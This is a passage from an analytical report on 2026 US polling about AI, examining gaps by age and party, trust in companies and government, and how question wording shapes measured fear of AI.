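The polls give little support to this explanation. In Quinnipiac's survey, 68% of Generation Z thought AI would do more harm than good in education, but so did 66% of millennials and 67% of Generation X (born 1965 to 1980). In the ABC poll, people in their thirties also seem somewhat more negative than older adults, and schooling can't explain that because nearly all people in their thirties had finished their education before ChatGPT existed. A better test would be to compare people aged 18 to 24 with those aged 25 to 29, many of whom had also finished their education by then.

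### Distrust of institutions

Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, thinks young people's view of AI is part of a wider pessimism and that AI is an easy thing to blame. He described them as "thumbs-down on everything". In his firm's poll, 48% rated the economy as poor. When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, a larger share than chose either party. Despite this pessimism, 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

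Gallup's figures on trust support Beschloss more directly. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. A person can like a chatbot and still expect the companies behind it to use the technology badly, which would explain why young adults in these polls are comfortable using AI but judge it harshly. But disliking AI could also cause the distrust, and distrust is not confined to the youngest adults. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Generation Z and 56% of millennials thought AI development was controlled by people who did not represent their interests.

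Until recently, young adults were less concerned about AI than their elders. General pessimism can explain the reversal only if that pessimism is new or has only recently spread to AI. Party affiliation probably also accounts for some of the gap, since young adults lean Democratic and Democrats view AI more negatively.

Weak hiring and falling trust in business fit the timing best. They may be connected, because a graduate who blames AI for job rejections has little reason to trust the companies using it. To test the hiring explanation, a pollster could compare young adults looking for work in occupations exposed to AI with those who have secure jobs elsewhere. If both groups had become equally more negative about AI, hiring would be a poor explanation. None of the polls above gives that breakdown.

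## The gap between Democrats and Republicans

Americans' opinions on AI differ by party at least as much as by age. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 16 points, compared with 12 points between adults under 30 and those 40 and older. Republicans were nearly evenly split, with 51% calling AI good for society.

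ABC News reports that most Democrats (55%) also called AI bad for them personally, while most Republicans (57%) called it good. Independents were divided, 50% to 49%. All three groups were somewhat more positive about AI's effect on themselves than on society, by similar margins of 8 points among Democrats, 9 among independents and 6 among Republicans.

### The harms that divide the parties most

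The table ranks the AI questions for which ABC News gives figures for both parties, starting with the widest gap. The first two columns are percentages. A minus sign means more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of increasing economic inequality | 66 | 36 | 30 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80 | 54 | 26 |
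| Oppose a new data center in their community | 81 | 58 | 23 |
| Little or no chance of many new jobs | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| AI is bad for society | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Big chance of US dominance in AI technology | 25 | 41 | −16 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make decisions | 68 | 55 | 13 |
| Big chance of easier everyday tasks | 29 | 42 | −13 |
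| Big chance of many new jobs | 9 | 17 | −8 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 14 points wider on inequality than on extinction, a difference too large to be sampling error. The gaps on extinction and decision-making differ by only 3 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

Gaps in percentage points can understate a divide when few people in either party see a high risk, as with extinction. Comparing odds avoids this problem. Democrats' odds of seeing a high risk were 3.5 times Republicans' on inequality, 2.1 times on extinction and 1.7 times on decision-making, the same order as in percentage points.

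The party gap is harder to estimate for hacking and job losses, because ABC News reports only that majorities of every group saw a high risk. The gap could still be wide. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each make up 30% of adults and independents 40%. If 65% of independents saw a high risk of job losses, the national figure of 65% could come from 65% of each party, or from 79% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. The real gap is probably between those two cases. The Washington Times (2026) describes a May survey in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers or wages.

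Most of the gaps over what AI will do fall between 8 and 18 points, whether the question is about extinction or everyday chores. This looks like one general difference in attitude, with Democrats more negative about nearly everything. Inequality stands out because the parties were already arguing about it, whereas neither had a traditional position on whether people might forget how to make decisions. Democrats have long been more likely than Republicans to consider inequality a serious problem, so people can answer this question based on their views about taxes and wages, without any particular view of AI.

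Income, by contrast, made little difference to the answers about inequality, so political outlook seems to predict this fear much better than what a person stands to gain or lose.

The share of Republicans who saw a high risk, 36%, may also understate how many expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. A Republican could expect AI's owners to become very rich and not see that as much of a harm. A pollster could test this by asking whether AI will make incomes more unequal and, separately, how bad that would be. If the parties agreed on the first question and split on the second, the 30-point gap between them would reflect a difference in values.

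### How new the gap is

A few years ago, Republicans were the more worried party. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). By June 2025, the shares were 50% and 51%. The Democratic share had risen steadily from 31% in 2021.

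Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison concluded from their October 2025 survey that AI was "not a polarized issue". In December 2025, Navigator Research found a modest divide. AI's net favorability (favorable minus unfavorable views) was +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents. Navigator noted that the parties were closer on AI than on most other issues.

By the end of 2025, Republicans had overtaken Democrats as the more positive party, and they have remained so since. Pew's 1-point gap in June 2025 and ABC's 16-point gap in October 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the two polls asked different questions. Pew also counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while the ABC figures count them as independents.

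### Trump's "hoax" posts and the White House accord

The dispute became openly partisan in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other technology leaders called for slower development or more government oversight. President Trump responded in a series of social media posts on September 14. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to warnings about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that restrictions would help China, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

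*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He listed the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. That day, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage at a conference when Trump phoned him and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

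Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump invited industry leaders to lunch at the White House. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk among the guests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) describes the standards as voluntary. Trump compared the document to a constitution.

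The signatories and Trump's advisers disagreed about what the accord had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use.

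Ipsos began its interviews ten days after the lunch. By then, anyone following the news knew that the president thought the talk of extinction was a hoax and blamed the other party for it.

### Whether people follow their leaders

Few people have time to study AI, so many may adopt the views of politicians they trust and reject the views of those they distrust. This would give Republicans a reason to dismiss the warnings after September 14 and Democrats a reason to take them more seriously.

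Navigator Research has the best data on the timing. Among Republicans, favorable minus unfavorable views of AI fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September 2026, then rose to +15 in the first days of October, just after the White House lunch. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error for the change would be about 13 points, so Republican views probably did recover, but the recovery may have been much smaller than 16 points.

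Loyalty to Trump can't explain the whole recovery, since the score for all Americans also rose by 10 points. If Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, their 16-point rise accounts for about 6 of those points (0.4 × 16). The other 4 came from everyone else, whose score would have risen by about 6 points on average. Many of these people dislike Trump, and 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the White House event. A simpler explanation is that the frightening news of early September was fading.

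Inequality divides the parties most, by a wide margin. If people were mainly repeating their leaders, extinction should divide them most, because Trump's posts attacked the idea that AI would destroy humanity. Many Republicans also disagree with Trump on regulation and data centers. He favors self-policing, but 54% of Republicans think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. He promotes data centers, but 58% of Republicans oppose having one in their community. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that even among the strongest supporters of his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, only 25% would support an AI data center nearby and 42% would oppose it.

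A change of president does seem to affect how much people trust the government to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 61% in February 2026. Among Democrats, the share rose from 54% to 74%. A change in the technology is very unlikely to explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

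Democrats who wanted more AI oversight also had a reason to lose confidence apart from party loyalty. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight in 2025 and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026, which left less oversight for over a year. Both explanations fit the change in Democrats' opinion, and polls of this kind can't separate them.

### Views on regulation

Republicans usually want less regulation than Democrats do, and this could shape their fears about AI. Someone who dislikes government rules has a reason to doubt dangers that would justify them, just as someone who wants more rules can have a reason to believe in those dangers.

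The evidence for this is weak, because most Republicans support regulating AI. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. The 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is less than half the 26-point gap in the ABC poll. The ABC question asked whether the government was doing enough, so the answers partly reflect what people thought of the Trump administration.

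The partisan gap in trust also depends heavily on who regulates AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in the spring of 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and about a third trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the European Union.

### Companies close to the administration

Democrats may also distrust AI because they see the companies behind it as Trump's allies. The parties' views of these companies hardly differed in 2024, when Pew found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. OpenAI's reputation score that year was just 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026, the difference was 12 points, according to Axios (2026), and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Over the same two years, the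 companies' leaders became frequent visitors to the White House. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Huang and Sacks as advisers to Trump on AI.

The timing fits well, and distrust of this kind would make people more negative about many harms at once. Anyone who thinks a company is careless or greedy has reason to expect more hacking, more layoffs and less protection against a catastrophe. This distrust could explain the general gap of 8 to 18 points, but not the much wider gap on inequality.

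Republicans' views of individual technology leaders support this explanation only in part. In Navigator's October survey, Republicans viewed Musk favorably by a net 31 points, although he had just backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so they evidently judge him on other grounds. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also appeared beside Trump on September 29, but Republicans still viewed him unfavorably by a net 12 points.

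Democrats' opinions of Anthropic would be a good test of whether political closeness causes the distrust. Anthropic has quarreled with the administration, while OpenAI and Nvidia have mostly stayed on better terms with it, so Democrats should think better of Anthropic if closeness is the cause. The difference might be small, however, since 83% of Americans did not know who Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was.

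The change of government and the companies' move toward Trump fit the timing of the reversal better than the other explanations do. Older disagreements about the economy better explain why inequality is at the top of the ranking. Loyalty to Trump probably also contributes, but much less than one might expect after a month in which he made AI a test of loyalty.

### How much of the age gap comes from party

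Young adults are more Democratic than older ones, so party could explain part of the 12-point age gap on whether AI is bad for society. ABC News does not publish the party shares by age, so the shares in this table are invented.

| Group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 40 and older | 30% | 35% | 35% |

Suppose age made no difference, and everyone answered like the average member of their party. The share of adults under 30 calling AI bad for society would then be

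0.35 × 63 + 0.45 × 58 + 0.20 × 47 ≈ 57.6%.

For those 40 and older it would be

0.30 × 63 + 0.35 × 58 + 0.35 × 47 ≈ 55.7%.

Party alone would account for about 2 of the 12 points. The other 10 would have to come from younger people being more negative than older people in the same party.

Other plausible shares give a similar answer. Replacing one Republican with a Democrat in a group of 100 people raises the share calling AI bad by only 0.16 points, because the parties are 16 points apart. Such replacements could produce the whole age gap only if the Republican share were 75 points lower among the young than among the old, which is a larger difference than exists between any real age groups.

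Age explains even less of the party gap. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 22% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans were under 30. About 65% of people under 30 and 55% of everyone older called AI bad for society, so the extra young Democrats would account for 0.09 × 10, or about 1, of the 16 points. A pollster with the individual answers could estimate this better by comparing young and old members of each party, since the national party averages already include some of the effect of age.

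### Trust in the parties and in Trump

Neither party has persuaded many people that it can handle AI. When Ipsos asked half the sample which party they trusted to do a better job on AI, 49% said neither, 26% the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally. "Neither" was a more common answer on AI than on any of the other 12 issues, with corruption next at 41%. Each party also got its lowest score on AI.

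The Democrats' 7-point lead is larger than sampling error would explain. Because both shares come from the same people, and nobody can choose both parties' separate answers, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*),

which is about 3.7 points for shares of 26% and 19% among some 1,270 people. The lead seems to be recent. ABC News reports that Americans were roughly split between the parties in April, when about half also trusted neither. An NBC News poll of registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) describes, had the Republicans ahead by 1 point in early March.

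| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19 | 20 | 33 both inadequate, 24 little difference |
| Fox News, April | 51 | 46 | – |
| Navigator Research, October | 32 | 23 | 44 neither or unsure |
| ABC News, October | 26 | 19 | 49 neither, 6 both equally |

In the Fox News (2026) poll, 97% of voters chose a party, probably because the question pushed them to pick one. Each party's share is about twice as high as in the other polls, but many of those voters may have had only a slight preference. Among Republicans, 13% chose the Democrats.

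In the ABC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 30% approved. Disapproval was 92% among Democrats and 75% among independents. About six in ten Republicans identified with the MAGA movement, and 80% of them approved, compared with 49% of other Republicans, so approval among all Republicans was about 68%. The parties were therefore some 60 points apart on Trump's handling of AI, about twice the widest gap over AI itself.

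The table compares this result with three others, including one from a November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters reported in EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column excludes people who gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. All numbers are percentages.

| Poll, 2026 | Disapprove, or handled poorly | Approve, or handled well | Negative share of those with a view |
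|---|---|---|---|
| UMass, September | 57 | 23 | 71 |
| Navigator Research, October | 52 | 33 | 61 |
| ABC News, October | 67 | 30 | 69 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | 56 | 26 | 68 |

Disapproval was 11 points higher in the ABC poll than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, mainly because nearly everyone in the ABC poll gave an opinion. Among people who gave one, about seven in ten were negative in every poll except Navigator's.

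UMass Poll published its results on the day Trump wrote the "hoax" posts, so its 1,000 respondents had already answered and the posts did not cause their disapproval. The negative share had risen 7 points since March, and the share choosing the harshest answer, "not well at all," had also risen 7 points, from 36% to 43%.

Democrats have gained little from Trump's unpopularity on AI. At least about 41% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI but did not say they trusted the Democrats more.

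## How question wording changes the measured level of fear

Other pollsters in 2026 found quite different balances from the ABC poll's 57% bad and 42% good. In March, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that 47% expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative and 16% entirely or mostly positive. Pew's February survey found that 40% were negative about AI's impact over 20 years and 16% were positive. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) covers the same question. But on October 1–5, just before Ipsos began its interviews, Navigator Research found an almost even split, with 46% viewing AI favorably and 45% unfavorably.

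Real changes of opinion probably explain little of this. The pollsters asked different questions and, above all, offered different answers.

### The effect of a middle answer

YouGov's March question let people answer that AI's good and bad effects would be equal, and 27% did. Another 10% or so took no position. ABC News reports no middle answer, and only 1% of its respondents took neither side.

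If YouGov had made its March respondents choose between "good" and "bad," and the results had matched October's, most of the 37% who were in the middle or unsure would have counted as optimists. Of those 37 percentage points, 26 would have gone to "good," 10 to "bad" and 1 to no answer. This is only an illustration, because the two polls also differ in date, sample and wording.

NBC News asked the same 1,000 registered voters two questions about AI around the start of March, which allows a cleaner comparison. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI negatively, 26% viewed it favorably, and 28% held neither view. When asked whether AI's costs or benefits were greater, 57% chose the costs and 34% the benefits. Fewer people took neither side on the second question, so the negative and positive shares were both larger, but the ratio between them hardly changed (1.8 on the first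 question and 1.7 on the second).

Experiments suggest that this is the usual pattern. In the 1970s, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked random groups of respondents the same question with and without a middle answer. Offering the middle answer typically moved another 10% to 20% of people into it, mostly drawing from both sides in proportion to their size.

YouGov's March result doesn't fit that pattern. If a middle answer had shrunk both sides of the ABC result in proportion, the 63% who took a side in March would have split into about 36% negative and 27% positive. The actual split was 47% to 16%. The answer labels may explain the difference. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens a very similar question, but replaced "mostly positive" with "somewhat positive" and used "neither positive nor negative" as the middle answer. The negative share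 was almost unchanged at 46%, while the positive share nearly doubled to 31%.

Someone who expects AI to do a little more good than harm can choose "somewhat positive," but if the option is "mostly positive," they may say the effects will be equal instead. YouGov used separate samples, so this wasn't an experiment, but opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks.

Other pollsters' results show how many people can choose an "equal" answer when it is offered. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that only 9% chose the positive answer in Gallup and Pew surveys that offered a middle one. The Pew survey, from June, is the latest in the series covered by Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). All numbers in the table are percentages. A dash means that the pollster offered no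 middle answer or that the share who chose it is not available. The last column leaves out people who did not take a side.

| Poll, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Negative share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57 | 42 | – | 58 |
| NBC News, March | Costs or benefits greater | 57 | 34 | – | 63 |
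| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or good in daily life | 55 | 34 | – | 62 |
| YouGov, April | Effects on society | 46 | 31 | 17 (neither) | 60 |
| YouGov for *The Economist*, March | Effects on society | 47 | 16 | 27 (equal) | 75 |
| Pew, February | Impact on society | 40 | 16 | 31 (equal) | 71 |
| Gallup, May | More harm or good | 39 | 9 | – | 81 |
| Pew, June | Concerned or excited | 52 | 9 | 37 (equal) | 85 |
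| Navigator Research, October | Favorable or unfavorable | 45 | 46 | – | 49 |

Offering a middle answer therefore tends to lower the percentage who call AI bad, but it can lower the percentage who call it good even more, which makes the public look more negative on balance. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* shows the same pattern, with 35% negative and 10% positive about AI's impact today and a majority choosing "mixed."

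Offering a "not sure" option also affects the results. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that Pew often includes this option because most people don't have AI on their minds. On some questions, about a fifth of people choose it. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked good or bad, but many of them may have had only a slight leaning, or none until they read the question.

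### Risk, concern and fear

The measured level of fear also depends on the word a pollster uses for the feeling. In its April survey, YouGov let people select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47% and "skeptical" with 38%. Only 23% chose "scared," the same share as "hopeful." A journalist could accurately report that either a quarter or half of Americans fear AI, depending on which word counts as fear.

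Asking about risk probably raises the figures for harms that would mostly affect other people, or that are terrible but unlikely. Asking about worry should raise the figures for harms that could affect respondents directly, such as a scam or a higher electric bill, and lower them for more distant harms. But a question about concern can still produce the larger number if the pollster includes people who are only somewhat concerned. None of the polls above tested this by asking a random half of respondents about risk and the other half about worry.

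Pollsters can also ask for separate ratings of risks and benefits. The University of Wisconsin–Madison did this in October 2025 and found that fewer people rated AI very or extremely beneficial for society than rated it very or extremely risky. Respondents could give both ratings, but in the ABC poll, someone who thought AI was both very dangerous and very useful had to call it good or bad.

### Lists of harms and the order of questions

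The ABC poll named five harms and asked people to rate them. People are more likely to choose something when it is named. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote, and 58% of those who saw the economy on a list chose it, while only 35% of those who answered in their own words mentioned it.

The same effect should make the ABC figures higher than those from an open question. Someone may never have thought about AI hacking a bank, yet immediately agree that it is a high risk. People answering in their own words usually mention one or two things and leave out others they also believe. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* covers an earlier survey that let people explain their concern or excitement in their own words. Such answers are better evidence of what is already on people's minds than ratings,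 which also include concerns people agree with only when someone raises them.

Making people pick a single worry lowers the numbers further. In a poll described by Draeger, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. The figure for job losses is less than a third of the 65% who saw a high risk of many job losses in the ABC poll, but a person could see that risk and still worry more about something else. Higher electricity costs were not among ABC's five harms, so a prompted list can also leave out a common worry.

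Earlier questions can also change later answers. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. About 36% agreed when this question came first. About 73% agreed when it came after a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, presumably because refusing then seemed unfair.

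The direction of any question-order effect is harder to guess for the ABC poll. Respondents who had just rated hacking and job losses might have been in a gloomy mood and rated extinction higher, or extinction might have seemed remote by comparison. Rating five harms before the question about society would probably have raised the 57%, and rating the benefits first would probably have lowered it.

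Pollsters can reduce some of these effects by randomizing the order. In a survey by AP-NORC (2025), run by The Associated Press and a University of Chicago research center, half the sample saw the answers to a question about the country's direction in reverse order, so that any tendency to favor the first answer would benefit both equally. ABC News does not say whether Ipsos varied the order of the harms it listed.

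### Conclusions that survive a change of question

Roser compared five surveys with randomly recruited respondents, including the ABC poll. Each found more negative than positive views of AI. As in the ABC poll, strong opinions are also mostly negative when the answer options are worded differently. In YouGov's March poll, 14% chose "entirely negative" and 3% chose "entirely positive"; in April, 24% chose "very negative" and 8% chose "very positive".

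The claim that *most* Americans view AI negatively has less support. It holds in three of the five surveys Roser compared but not in Gallup's, where 39% expected more harm than good. Republicans' apparent comfort with AI also depends on the question asked. In the ABC poll, 51% of them called AI good for society, but in Pew's June survey 49% were more concerned than excited and around one in ten were more excited than concerned.

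Roser's title is too sweeping for questions about people's own lives. Positive and negative answers tied in the ABC poll, and in YouGov's April survey 31% expected AI's effects on their own life to be positive and 28% negative. Pew and Quinnipiac, however, found more negative than positive answers to such questions. But in the April survey, too, the net score was lower for society than for people's own lives. The gap was 18 points, close to the 16 points in the ABC and Pew polls.

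Navigator's near-even split is a harder test. Roser's rule excludes it because Navigator Research uses an opt-in panel of volunteers. He has good reason to exclude such polls. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew's randomly recruited panel put the share at 3%.

But an opt-in panel alone doesn't explain an even split, because YouGov also surveys volunteers and found clearly negative opinion. In another online poll of registered voters, conducted in March by Napolitan News Service (2026), 47% of men and 32% of women agreed that AI is good for America, or roughly 39% overall. The question doesn't explain the split either, since Fox News (2026) asked voters in April whether their view of AI was favorable or unfavorable, and 54% said unfavorable.

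Navigator's September survey, in which unfavorable views were nine points ahead, fits Roser's claim. If the October survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on its one-point favorable lead is about 6 points, so opinion may still have leaned slightly negative. A panel somewhat friendlier to AI and a calmer month after September's warnings could together have produced the October result. That result casts more doubt on the size of the negative majority than on its existence.

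GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of American and British surveys, is more cautious than Roser. It found mixed evidence on whether people are more positive or negative about AI, though expectations may lean toward concern. The agreement among Roser's five surveys is stronger evidence about the United States in 2026, because he chose them for their sampling methods and they used quite different questions.

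### The speed of AI development

Americans agree more consistently that AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said this in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

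The table compares this with earlier results from Fox News, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and a YouGov poll for *The Economist* described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The numbers are percentages, and a dash means no figure is available or the pollster reported no such answer.

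| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59 | 33 | 6 | – |
| Pew, February | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| YouGov for *The Economist*, May | 71 | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64 | 27 | 8 | – |

A majority called the pace too fast even though the question offered "about right" as a middle answer. Pew's "not sure" option seems to have drawn people mainly from "about right" and "too slow," since Pew's "too fast" share is within a point of AP-NORC's. The September warnings had little visible effect on the "too fast" share.

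People who think AI is developing too fast may still like it. About half of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation, and about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control, so many people could want both.

### How much AI matters to voters

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns. When Navigator Research asked 1,000 registered voters about 22 issues in December 2025, AI came near the bottom, below abortion and about level with vaccines and censorship (*Navigator Update*, 2026). The published figures imply that about 7% put AI among their top five priorities, compared with 42% for health care. In The Argument's poll from early summer 2026, few voters ranked AI in their top two issues either.

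Both polls came before September's warnings, so AI may have ranked higher by the midterms. But when a poll asks voters to rank issues, someone who is very worried about AI can still put rent and medical bills first. The ABC respondents rated each harm of AI without comparing it with anything outside AI, so their high-risk ratings don't indicate which issues would decide their votes.

Concern about AI can change a person's vote only if they also see a difference between the candidates, and many don't. In Navigator's October survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. AP-NORC found that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten in each party thought neither was better.

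AI can still affect elections through issues that voters think of as local or economic. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers had become prominent in major races before the midterms. Someone who votes against a candidate for supporting a nearby data center may tell a pollster that electricity prices decided their vote. None of these polls measured how many votes AI changed.
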